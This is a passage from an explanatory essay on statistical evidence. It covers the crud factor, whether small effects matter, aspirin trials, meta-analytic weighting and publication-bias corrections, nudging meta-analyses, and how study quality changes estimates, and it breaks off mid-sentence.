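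Another convention, called "small telescopes", is useful for replications. It sets the limit at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. The name comes from an analogy with astronomy. If a larger telescope finds nothing where a smaller one seemed to show a planet, the smaller one probably didn't detect a planet either. Lakens applies this to a study in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. The study had 21 people per group, which gives a limit of d = 0.48. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale and rejected effects as large as the limit. This shows that the original study was poor evidence for the claim, but not that the effect is too small to matter. The smaller the original study, the larger the effects that this method leaves open.

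Whoever sets the limit can influence the answer in either direction. A low limit makes an effect almost impossible to rule out, and a high one makes a real harm easy to dismiss, as with the tobacco industry's proposed cut-off for relative risk. The usual protection is to set the limit before seeing the data and to state it alongside the conclusion, because "no meaningful effect" is a very different claim if the limit was 0.9 than if it was 0.2.

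### When everything is correlated with everything else

Readers can mistake an unproven effect for an absent one, but large observational datasets create the opposite risk, because almost any two things that researchers measure about people in them will have a statistically significant association.

The psychologist Paul Meehl called this the "crud factor". Meehl (1990) describes an unpublished analysis he and David Lykken did of a 1966 questionnaire completed by 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They compared every pair of 15 variables, including father's occupation, birth order, religion, leisure activities and whether the student liked school. All 105 associations were statistically significant. When they split the leisure activities and school clubs into separate items, 92% of the resulting 990 associations were significant. For example, 83% of Baptist students enjoyed dancing, compared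 with 68% of Lutherans.

With 57,000 people, a correlation of only 0.008 is statistically significant. Meehl stresses that these associations are real. They exist because family background, genes, income and upbringing influence nearly everything about a person and are themselves connected. But they provide very little support for any particular theory. Meehl imagines psychologists who pick a theory and two variables at random, then pretend that the theory predicts a correlation in a randomly chosen direction. In a large enough sample, about half of these meaningless predictions would succeed, because nearly every pair of variables is correlated and half of the guesses about direction would be right.

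Meehl exempts experiments in which researchers assign the treatment at random, since a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's income or upbringing. A very small but significant difference in a well-run randomised trial is therefore probably an effect of the treatment, even if it is too small to matter, whereas the same difference in a survey may have almost any cause. Lykken thought Meehl's exemption too generous.

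It is unclear how large a correlation has to be to stand out from this background. Meehl wrote that nobody had accurate information, but he thought the background was often far from trivial. For example, scales on the same personality test typically correlated at 0.35 to 0.40. Some researchers suggest testing correlations against 0.1 instead of zero. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* reports that even the non-significant correlations in its sample of studies were larger on average than they would be if the true values were zero. The crud factor would produce this pattern, but so would small studies of real effects.

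*Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) observes that researchers often use the term "crud" to dismiss tiny but statistically significant effects, and that they commonly misunderstand it. A correlation of 0.05 might be background noise or the trace of a real cause. We can't tell which from its size alone, and someone who dislikes the finding will be tempted to assume it is noise. A randomised experiment, or a theory that predicts more than the existence of a correlation, would be better evidence.

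### Do small effects matter?

Psychologists have argued for several years about whether small effects matter. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in 2019 that a correlation of 0.05, tiny by the usual standards, could have important consequences in the long run. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, went further and called small effects the "indispensable foundation" of psychology. They reasoned from genetics, where thousands of genes each contribute a little to a trait. If behaviour has as many causes, they argued, each will have a small effect, and journals that demand large effects will publish exaggerated ones and overlook real ones.

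A small effect can become large in the long run because repeated improvements add up faster than the variation due to luck. Suppose something improves a person's performance by 0.05 standard deviations each time, and luck varies independently between occasions. Over 100 occasions, the improvements add up to 5 single-occasion standard deviations, while the variation due to luck grows only by the square root of 100, to 10. The total therefore improves by half of its own standard deviation, ten times the original effect.

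This depends on the assumption about luck. If people's scores differ mainly because some people are consistently better than others, the spread of the totals grows as fast as the improvement, and d stays at 0.05. The improvement must also keep happening. People get used to things, resist attempts to influence them, and often return to their usual mood after a change in circumstances. *Not all effects are indispensable*, by Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, lists these as reasons why an effect may shrink outside the laboratory. It also lists reasons why an effect may grow. In one example, an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, messages about voting affected both the people who received them and their close friends.

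Anvari and colleagues argue that anyone who says a small effect matters should state which of these processes will apply and why the opposing ones will not. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered any argument against its importance.

Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, reject more of the case for small effects. Geneticists have a finite list of genes and can measure them accurately, while psychologists have no such list and often use questionnaires too crude to detect small effects reliably. They also say that journals demand statistical significance rather than large effects, and that small studies can reach significance only by overestimating the effect, as the trials in Literature A did.

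Davis-Stober and colleagues (2023) compared the estimates in recent meta-analyses with a baseline of randomly chosen conclusions. They found that results involving small effects were indistinguishable from that baseline, even if all the effects were real. A small effect may matter a great deal, but we can learn little about it from a study too small to measure it.

The critics seem to be right about the burden of proof. Small effects can matter, but they can also be worthless, so we need evidence about the particular effect. However, Götz and colleagues are right that smallness on a standardised scale is a bad reason to dismiss a finding, as the example that both sides use shows.

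### Aspirin and heart attacks

The Physicians' Health Study, which began in the early 1980s, randomly assigned 22,071 male American doctors to take aspirin or a placebo every other day. After about five years, 139 of those taking aspirin had had a heart attack, compared with 239 of those taking the placebo. Aspirin reduced the risk by 44%, yet the correlation between taking it and having a heart attack was only about 0.03 (ignoring the sign).

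The correlation is low mainly because about 98% of the doctors did not have a heart attack, whichever pill they took. Even if aspirin had prevented every heart attack in the group that took it, the correlation would have been only about 0.10, which psychologists conventionally call small. Primbs and colleagues compare this to measuring the benefit of bulletproof vests in a population where hardly anyone gets shot. They conclude that it makes no sense to call 0.03 small regardless of context, but also that the example does little to show that small effects in psychology matter. A trial of a depression treatment normally recruits depressed people, so most participants could benefit, and a small effect can't be explained by a large number of participants who were never at risk.

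For rare outcomes, counts of people are more useful than correlations. In the Physicians' Health Study, aspirin prevented about nine heart attacks per 1,000 men over five years. That benefit has to be weighed against the bleeding aspirin causes. Cardiovascular deaths were almost equal, with 81 in the aspirin group and 83 in the placebo group.

Three large trials reported in 2018 weakened the case for giving aspirin to people with no history of heart disease or stroke. One of them, ASCEND, followed 15,480 people with diabetes for over seven years. Serious vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, affected 8.5% of those taking aspirin and 9.6% of those taking a placebo, but major bleeding affected 4.1% of the aspirin group and 3.2% of the placebo group. For every 1,000 people who took it, aspirin prevented a serious vascular event in about 11 and caused a major bleed in about nine.

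In ASPREE, a trial of 19,114 people, most of them over 70, cardiovascular disease was 5% less common with aspirin, with a confidence interval from 17% less common to 8% more common. Major bleeding was 38% more common with aspirin. ARRIVE, a trial of 12,546 people at moderate cardiovascular risk, found no significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

The earlier result may have been right. By 2018 fewer people smoked and many more took statins and blood pressure drugs, so there were probably fewer heart attacks for aspirin to prevent, but it still caused bleeding. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against people aged 60 or over starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and said people aged 40 to 59 with a raised risk should decide individually. Aspirin was once a model of a small effect that matters, but for many people the benefit is now too small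 to justify the risk of bleeding.

### When an average of zero hides opposite effects

Ruling out a meaningful average effect does not rule out meaningful effects on individuals. If a treatment helps half of patients by 0.2 standard deviations and harms the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero regardless of sample size.

A treatment's effect nearly always varies from person to person. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest that researchers planning a trial start with the effect they expect when a treatment works as intended, then allow for people it will not reach or will help less. Their paper's rough default is that half of people will not respond and the rest will get half of the intended effect on average, so an intended effect of 0.8 becomes an average of 0.2. They also allow for a few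 people whom the treatment makes worse, such as students who study less because they are getting extra help.

The claim that a mixture of benefit and harm cancels out is much stronger. Anvari and colleagues describe marriage programmes in the United States that had a positive effect at one site, a negative effect at another and no effect at the other six. They suggest that the programmes, designed from research on middle-class couples, did not suit poorer couples with other priorities. That could be right. If the programmes did nothing anywhere, and each site made one test at the 5% level, there would be only about a 3% chance of finding at least one significant benefit and at least one significant harm among the eight sites. But if each site measured several outcomes, chance could produce this pattern much more easily. An explanation that someone thinks of after seeing the results also needs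 testing on new couples.

To test such a claim, researchers have to compare the effects in the two groups directly. A significant result in women but not in men isn't enough, since that often happens by chance when the effect is the same in both. The direct comparison is less precise than the overall result. When the groups are equal in size, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. Gelman and colleagues point out that detecting a difference half as large as the main effect therefore takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

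Effects that cancel out are easier to detect because the difference between them is large. Effects of +0.2 and −0.2 differ by 0.4, and a trial with 800 people per group would have about a 98% chance of detecting that difference if the researchers knew how to divide the participants. They should choose the division in advance, using something they measured before treatment began. Ideally, a second trial would then find the same pattern.

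Researchers may be able to detect opposite effects even if they don't know how to divide the participants. If half of the treated people in a trial improve by 0.5 standard deviations and half get worse by 0.5, regardless of where they started, the standard deviation of the treated group's scores will be about 12% larger than the placebo group's. If a treatment wears off quickly, researchers can also give the same people the treatment and the placebo several times each and see whether the same individuals keep responding.

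A narrow interval around a zero average also limits the size of any undiscovered group of patients who benefit, and how much they could be gaining. If a trial has ruled out an average benefit of 0.05, a tenth of patients could still be gaining nearly 0.5 while the treatment does nothing for the rest. But for half of patients to be gaining 0.5, the other half would have to be losing at least 0.4. Anyone claiming that the treatment works for that many people would have to explain why it harms so many others.

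## What does a meta-analysis settle, and when does it mislead?

Meta-analysis averages out chance errors, as it did for the streptokinase trials, but not a bias the studies share. If the studies measured different things, it may also be unclear what the average describes. The published result looks much the same in each case, usually one number with a narrow confidence interval.

### How the averaging works

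The usual method weights each study by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error (SE):

weight = 1 / SE²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

SE of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of weights)

In the common-effect model, a study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. The model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance.

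The random-effects model assumes instead that the true effect varies from study to study around some average. Reviewers estimate the variance of the true effects, written τ² (tau squared), and add it to each study's own variance:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

A huge study precisely estimates the effect of one version of the treatment in one setting. If the effect varies, that estimate is less informative about the average effect than the study's size suggests. A random-effects meta-analysis accounts for this by adding the same between-study variance, τ², to each study's own variance. This makes the weights more equal, so small studies count for more.

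This can change the answer a great deal. Suppose ten small trials, with about 50 people per group, each report a d of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. One large trial, with about 1,250 people per group, reports a d of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04. (Real trials would never agree as exactly as these ten.) In the common-effect model, each small trial has a weight of 25 and the large one has a weight of 625, so the pooled effect is:

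(10 × 25 × 0.4 + 625 × 0.02) / (10 × 25 + 625) ≈ 0.13

For the random-effects model, reviewers first measure how much the results disagree, using a statistic called Q:

Q = sum of weight × (effect − pooled effect)² ≈ 25.8

If the results differed only by chance, Q would average one less than the number of studies, which is 10 here. The most common method turns the excess into an estimate of τ²:

τ² = (25.8 − 10) / (sum of weights − sum of squared weights / sum of weights) = 15.8 / 421 ≈ 0.037

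The weight of each small trial then falls to 12.9 and that of the large trial to 25.6, so the pooled effect is:

(10 × 12.9 × 0.4 + 25.6 × 0.02) / (10 × 12.9 + 25.6) ≈ 0.34

| | Common-effect model | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight, ten small trials | 29% | 83% |
| Share of weight, large trial | 71% | 17% |
| Pooled d | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.49 |

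Both averages are statistically significant, and both are above the large trial's own confidence interval, which runs from −0.06 to 0.10.

Which number to believe depends on why the small trials differ from the large one. If specialists ran the small trials and delivered the treatment more carefully, 0.4 and 0.02 could each be right in their own setting, and neither average would describe either setting. If publication bias explains the difference, both averages are too high, the random-effects one by much more.

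There is reason to suspect bias in this example. A trial with a standard error of 0.2 needs a d of about 0.39 to be significant, so even if the true effect is 0.4, it has only about 52% power. The chance that all ten trials would be significant is then about one in 750. But if the true effect is 0.02, only about 3% of such trials would significantly favour the treatment, and researchers would have had to run over 300 to get ten that did. It is hard to believe that so many trials went unpublished, so flexible analysis would probably have to explain some of the significant results.

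Random effects is the usual choice when studies vary. But many studies have found it more biased than the alternatives when publication is selective, as Stanley, Cala and colleagues (2026) note in *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* They favour a compromise called unrestricted weighted least squares. It keeps the common-effect weights, so the average here would still be 0.13, but it widens the interval to about 0.01 to 0.25 to allow for the disagreement between studies. Across 172 meta-analyses in economics, it gave smaller averages than random effects, which they take as a sign of less bias because the known biases mostly inflate estimates.

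### How much the effects vary

Reviewers usually report heterogeneity, the variation in true effects between studies, as I² ("I squared"):

I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / Q

In the example, I² is 15.8 / 25.8, or 61%. This is the share of the variation in results that chance does not explain, but people often read it as a measure of how widely the effects vary. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. If every trial has a standard error of 0.2, I² will be about 20%. If every trial has a standard error of 0.04, it will be about 86%. The true effects vary equally in both cases, but I² is higher in the second because larger trials have less random error.

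A prediction interval is more useful. It gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall:

pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies (about 2.26 for 11 studies). For the random-effects average of 0.34, the prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.81. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it keeps shrinking as reviewers add studies. The prediction interval also includes the variation between settings, which adding studies does not remove, so it stops shrinking at about two τ either side of the average.

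*Enhancing goals of care discussions* reviews prompts that encourage doctors to talk to patients about what they want from their care. Across 37 studies, the odds of such a conversation were 4.2 times as high with a prompt, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 6.3. The prediction interval was much wider, from 0.37 to 46.7. So prompts seem to work on average, but a hospital that introduces one could see anything from a large fall in the odds to an enormous rise. Without the two most influential studies, the prediction interval was still 0.55 to 19.6.

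### Meta-analyses against large replications

The best check on a meta-analysis is a large study that publication bias could not have affected. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with replications in which many laboratories followed one plan, registered in advance. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the effects, and the meta-analytic estimates were almost three times as large on average. Three methods of correcting for bias did little to reduce the difference.

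A meta-analysis of 34 studies with 840 infants estimated their preference for baby talk over ordinary adult speech at d = 0.67. When 67 laboratories tested 2,329 infants, the estimate was 0.35. The confidence intervals did not overlap, but both results showed that infants prefer baby talk.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, replied to Kvarven and colleagues that meta-analyses are still informative. Effects with larger meta-analytic estimates also tended to have larger replication estimates, with a correlation of 0.72. The line that best fits the 15 pairs is:

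replication estimate = 0.80 × meta-analytic estimate − 0.18

On this line, a meta-analytic estimate of 0.4 corresponds to a replication estimate of 0.14, and one of 0.2 corresponds to roughly zero. The line is based on only 15 pairs, so it is a rough guide at best.

Lewis and colleagues also doubted that publication bias could explain the whole gap. As a worst case, they assumed that every significant result in the expected direction was published because of bias, so they discarded those results and averaged the rest. In the 13 meta-analyses where they could do this, the average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but eight of the 13 estimates were still larger than the corresponding replication estimates.

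This is a good argument that selection by statistical significance is not the only cause. It is weaker against bias in general, because it assumes that the published null results are a fair sample of all null results. If researchers publish null results more often when they lean in the expected direction, or if flexible analysis raised some estimates that still fell short of significance, the remaining studies are biased too.

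Real differences between the studies may explain some of the gap. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, British students who were not Muslim imagined meeting a British Muslim, which was meant to make them more willing to do so in real life. The replication used "Muslim" as the outgroup at 34 of its 35 sites, although the sites were in nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably differs. In another case, an experiment on how people learn categories originally found a d of 1.49, but the first replication found only 0.17. After the researchers removed several minor differences in method, a later replication found 0.71. Those small details seem to have mattered, but 0.71 is still less than half of the original effect.

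In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each laboratory's result from the earlier meta-analysis, both in the baby-talk project and in another on whether infants prefer helpful characters. They assumed a severity of publication bias based on evidence from many other meta-analyses, rather than estimating it from the studies being analysed. Correcting for bias improved the forecasts, and they recommend doing so by default when using a meta-analysis to forecast a replication. But in the project on helpful characters, none of their 95% prediction intervals contained 95% of the laboratories' results.

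### Tests that find no publication bias

Reviewers often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect size against its standard error. Without bias, large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small null results are missing, one side of the funnel is thin and the small studies average higher than the large ones. Egger's test checks whether effect sizes rise with the standard error.

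A non-significant test for publication bias does not show that there is none. Reviewers who are tempted to report that it does would be making the mistake that Altman and Bland criticised in clinical trials, treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, simulated 300 studies with an average effect of 0.30, then deleted 118 of them, about half of the null and negative results. The pooled estimate rose to 0.36, but Egger's test did not detect the bias (p = 0.21).

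More studies do not necessarily solve this. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) found in simulations that tests for publication bias had low power even with 1,000 studies when effect sizes varied and the data did not fit the test's assumptions. Schimmack recommends estimating the amount of bias with a confidence interval. If the upper limit is low, the data rule out serious bias, much as an equivalence test rules out a meaningful effect. If it is high, most of the null results could be missing even if the test finds no bias.

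A significant Egger's test is ambiguous too, because publication bias isn't the only reason small studies may have larger effects. They may have recruited sicker patients or delivered the treatment more intensively, or researchers who expected a large effect may have recruited fewer people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* recommends correcting for publication bias whether or not a funnel plot or Egger's test suggests it.

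### Correcting the average

The main corrections use different clues, and each needs an assumption that the data can't fully check.

Funnel-plot regression fits a line relating the studies' effects to their standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero, where a study would be perfectly precise. One version, PET, uses the standard error as the predictor. Another, PEESE, uses its square, because selection hardly affects very precise studies and the line should therefore flatten near them. Reviewers normally use PEESE's estimate if PET's differs significantly from zero, and PET's otherwise. For the ten small trials and one large one, PET gives −0.08 and PEESE gives 0.00, both far below the pooled averages.

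Funnel-plot regression assumes that small studies would show the same average effect as large ones if nobody had selected the results. It fails when small studies really do have larger effects, and it is unreliable when there are few large studies to anchor the line. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* reports a meta-analysis of nine experiments on religion and generosity. The uncorrected standardised difference was 0.21. Trim-and-fill, an older method that adds mirror images of studies to replace those that seem to be missing, reduced it to 0.09, while funnel-plot regression gave −0.45. The regression result would mean that religious thoughts make people considerably less generous, which is hard to believe on the basis of nine varied experiments.

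Selection models instead estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published than null results. If they are five times as likely, each published null result represents five times as many studies as a published significant one, so it should get five times the weight. The common three-parameter model estimates this ratio together with the average effect and how much the true effect varies between studies. It usually assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve and that a result's chance of being published depends only on whether it is significant.

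Selection can also depend on a result's direction rather than its significance. Bartoš and Schimmack re-examined 37 trials of social comparison, in which people learn how their behaviour compares with that of others. The published average was 0.17. Egger's test had found no sign of bias (p = 0.64), and the three-parameter model found none either. But results just above zero were much more common than results just below it, which suggests that researchers had suppressed results in the wrong direction whether or not they were significant. Using a method that allowed for this, Bartoš and Schimmack estimated the average at −0.01, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.06.

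That method was robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which averages many models instead of relying on a single correction for publication bias. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes its 36 models. They cover every combination of an effect or none, heterogeneity or none, and nine treatments of publication bias: no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE. The models that predicted the data best get the most weight in the average. In one test on experiments about precognition (sensing future events), a conventional meta-analysis gave overwhelming evidence that it exists, while RoBMA gave almost none.

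*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports that RoBMA makes smaller errors than funnel-plot regression or selection models alone. But RoBMA averages 36 models that all describe any variation in effects with a bell curve. If most versions of a treatment do nothing and a few work very well, all the models are wrong in the same way, and averaging them cannot correct the error.

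Z-curve, which does not need a bell curve, divides each estimate by its standard error to get a z-statistic and keeps only those above 1.96, the significant ones. The studies probably had low power if most of these are barely above the threshold, and high power if many are far above it. From this, z-curve estimates what share of all tests, including unpublished ones, would be significant, and compares it with the share of published results that are significant. It assumes that researchers did not push results over the threshold by flexible analysis, and its intervals can be very wide. In Schimmack's simulations, its intervals for the amount of bias were reliable, while those from selection models contained the true amount only about half the time. Schimmack helped to develop z-curve, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

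Because their assumptions differ so much, the methods often disagree. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) applied several of them to 291 estimates of how much children fell behind during the pandemic. The uncorrected average was a loss of 0.14 standard deviations, or about a third of a normal year's progress. A selection model and RoBMA both gave 0.12, but PEESE gave 0.25. Luskova and colleagues distrust the PEESE result because researchers calculate d and its standard error from the same standard deviation, which can link the two even when nobody has selected the results. A method designed to break this link also gave about 0.12.

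The worst-case test, which discards every significant loss, gave an average gain of 0.02. This is little cause for alarm because the median sample was 50,000 students, and with samples that large, nearly any estimate that isn't significant has to be close to zero. Correction therefore changed the estimate of learning loss very little, and several methods with different weaknesses agree on roughly how large the loss was.

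### Nudging

Studies of nudging agree less well. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 447 effects from 212 publications, with a headline average d of 0.43. They also found signs of publication bias and calculated that the average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe.

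Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with RoBMA in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

| Method | Average d |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 |
| RoBMA, all estimates | 0.04 |
| RoBMA, most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 |
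| Selection model | −0.01 |
| Only studies with adequate power | 0.07 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.08 |

All five corrected averages are far below 0.43, but the title "No evidence for nudging" is easy to misread as evidence that the average effect is zero. When all the estimates were included, the Bayes factor was about 1, so the data favoured neither an average effect nor its absence. The most precise estimates favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. The evidence against an average effect was strongest for nudges about financial decisions (41 to 1) and nudges that only provide information (34 to 1). RoBMA's estimate of 0.04 also includes models in which the average effect is exactly zero. If we assume there is an effect, those models are excluded and the estimate roughly doubles to 0.08.

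The blog post *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), by Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, objects to the whole exercise. They looked at the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among nudges about food:

- Danish students were slightly less likely to choose a vegetarian meal when it was the "dish of the day" (d = −0.12).
- Text messages about bedtime had no significant effect on teenagers' sleep overall, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 white participants (d = 1.18).
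- People who were asked to imagine a restaurant meal were less likely to choose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes separately (d = −0.24). The researchers had expected this, so the result could equally have counted as positive.
- Customers in a cafeteria ate more pasta when the portions were 50% larger (d = 3.08).

Simmons and colleagues argue that an average of such results is meaningless, with or without a correction. The researcher who ran the pasta study told them that it did not involve a nudge. They also think a true average of zero is implausible, because some nudges, such as making people organ donors by default, clearly have large effects, and others would have to backfire to cancel them out.

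Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that the nudges were very different, and said that with hindsight their title should have been "No Overall Evidence". But they defended using the average to predict the effect of a nudge about which little else is known. They compared this to choosing a restaurant, where most people would trust 4.7 stars from 200 ratings over 5 stars from two, because a perfect score from two people is probably partly luck. For the same reason, they would use the results of similar nudges to lower the estimate for bedtime messages from 1.18 to about 0.07.

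This seems right for the bedtime messages, where the evidence comes from a subgroup of 20 teenagers. It works less well for a default with strong evidence of its own, because the average effect of other nudges adds little to an already precise estimate.

Maier and colleagues also estimated that only 21.5% of nudges have effects larger than 0.3. Their bell curve, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32, also implies that about 14% of nudges backfire by more than 0.3 and about 45% backfire to some extent. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so either researchers have left a great many failures unreported or the bell curve is wrong.

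*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Schimmack, 2026), on the blog Replication Index, explores the second explanation without ruling out the first: most nudges may do very little, while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published results would then look much the same, but the average effect would be well above zero. Schimmack shows that even in RoBMA's bell curve, the positive effects average 0.26. But any bell curve with an average near zero has a positive half, and a policymaker would get that benefit only by knowing in advance which nudges belong to it. Schimmack's z-curve estimate for all positive results, 0.37, does not rely on the bell curve, but its interval runs from 0.14 to 0.60.

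In *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich found that the published effects of nudges are clearly cut off on the low side. They think publication bias is the likely reason, but the data cannot rule out another explanation, that nudges rarely backfire. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses, covering over 1,600 studies, that found no reliable way to identify the settings in which nudges succeed. The review rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality.

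Complete sets of trials give better evidence on the average effect, because no results have been left out. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained every trial that two large "nudge units" had run in the United States and compared them with trials from academic journals to see how much the published record exaggerates. In the journal trials, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' 126 trials, which involved 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points, according to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the difference mainly to selective publication and low statistical power in the academic studies.

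An increase of 1.4 percentage points is a d of roughly 0.05, which is close to several of the corrected averages. The nudge units' average was also clearly different from zero. Government nudges may differ from academic ones, so this doesn't show what the average in the original meta-analysis should have been. But it makes 0.43 a very poor forecast for a government planning a nudge, and zero a slightly pessimistic one. An extra 1.4 people in every hundred may be worth having if the nudge is a sentence in a letter the government was going to send anyway.

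## How much does study quality change the answer?

Nudges looked about six times as effective in academic journals as in the complete records of two government nudge units. Estimates often shrink like this as studies improve. If flaws in the research produced the effect, the estimate should approach zero as researchers remove them. The estimate of a real effect may also shrink, because the same flaws exaggerate real effects, but it should settle above zero.

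### Rossi's stainless steel law

The sociologist Peter Rossi spent decades evaluating American social programmes. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), he proposed several half-serious "laws", each named after a metal to show how firmly he thought it held. The iron law is that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. The stainless steel law is that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect.

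Rossi attributed the second law to selection. People who join a programme are often the ones who would have done well anyway, and administrators may pick promising clients. Suppose a job-training course does nothing. Half of the unemployed people in a town are highly motivated, and 60% of them will find work within a year, compared with 40% of the rest. If 40% of the motivated people sign up and only 10% of the others do, 56% of the trainees will find work, compared with 48% of everyone else. A researcher who compares these groups will credit a useless course with 8 percentage points. If the researcher instead admits a random half of the applicants and compares them with the other half, any difference will be due to chance.

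Selection can also bias estimates downwards. If a programme takes the people who are worst off, a simple comparison may make it look harmful, and a better study will raise the estimate. The stainless steel law therefore holds only where the usual flaws make programmes look better than they are.

Even in 1987, Rossi called the iron law "somewhat spongy" and listed exceptions, including job training for women returning to work. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) said that the 1987 paper had embarrassed him, and that its laws had falsely appeared to rest on data when they were only a strong impression he had formed from reading many evaluations. He no longer thought either law could be taken seriously as first stated, because good evaluations had since found programmes that worked. He still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect.

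Rossi also believed that most evaluations came from small firms and agencies using weak designs and too few people. He concluded that in many areas nobody knows whether the programmes are worth anything, and added that this does not mean they are worthless.

A researcher at the Center for Global Development who had reviewed studies of microfinance (mostly small loans to poor people) also reported an impression, from reading them, that better studies found smaller effects.

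### Large trials in schools

Education offers a better test because the Education Endowment Foundation in England and a US government evaluation centre both commission large randomised trials of teaching programmes and publish every result. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analysed 141 of these trials, with over 1.2 million pupils, and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

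Earlier research had suggested much larger effects. A well-known synthesis of over 800 meta-analyses put the average effect in education at 0.40. Another review that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite found averages of 0.23 in non-randomized studies and 0.16 in randomized ones.

Removing bias explains only part of this decline. The large trials mostly use broad standardised tests, while smaller studies often use narrower tests the researchers wrote to match what they taught. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, cite median effects of 0.17 on narrow tests and 0.10 on broad ones. A programme could therefore have the same effect on pupils in both kinds of study and still look weaker in the larger, better study.

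An effect of 0.06 may also be worth having. Between the ages of about 10 and 12, a year of schooling and growing up raises reading scores on a standardised test by only about 0.23 standard deviations, so 0.06 is about a quarter of a year's progress.

If none of the 141 programmes worked, chance would produce three or four significant results in each direction. Four trials found significant harm and 32 found a significant benefit, so some of the programmes almost certainly work, but it is much harder to tell which. The average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a trial with an estimate of 0.06 would typically be compatible with any effect from −0.09 to 0.21. Using Bayes factors, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 38% of the trials as evidence for no effect, 23% as evidence for a benefit and 40% as uninformative.

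These trials were fairly large, with a median of 2,386 pupils, and an English trial costs around £500,000. But pupils in the same school resemble one another, so each extra pupil adds less information when researchers assign whole schools to a programme. The median confidence interval was 0.24 wide, whereas it would have been about 0.16 if researchers had assigned 2,386 unrelated pupils one by one. A typical trial would have needed about eight times as many schools to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06.

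Sims and colleagues find that English trials published up to 2025 are no more precise. They suggest that weaker designs may often be more useful for decisions, because comparing schools that adopted a programme with similar schools that did not is cheaper and can cover far more pupils. They could be right. Suppose a randomised trial has a standard error of 0.06 and no bias, while a non-randomised study has a standard error of 0.02 and a typical bias of 0.04. The non-randomised study's typical error is √(0.02² + 0.04²), or about 0.045, which is less than the trial's 0.06. But if the typical bias is 0.07, which is the gap between randomised and non-randomised studies in the review above, the error rises to about 0.073. If the bias usually favoured the programme, averaging many such studies would not remove it.

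### Good and bad trials of the same treatment

Better studies differ from worse ones in ways other than quality, as the school tests show. Meta-epidemiology reduces this problem by comparing trials of the same treatment. Researchers collect many meta-analyses, compare the results of stronger and weaker trials within each, and average the differences.

They usually express the result as a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower odds ratio means a larger benefit.

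ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio in weaker trials / odds ratio in stronger trials

A ratio below 1 means that the weaker trials show a larger benefit. Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, applied this method to 228 meta-analyses containing 2,443 trials. They used the judgements that Cochrane's reviewers had already made about each trial's risk of bias:

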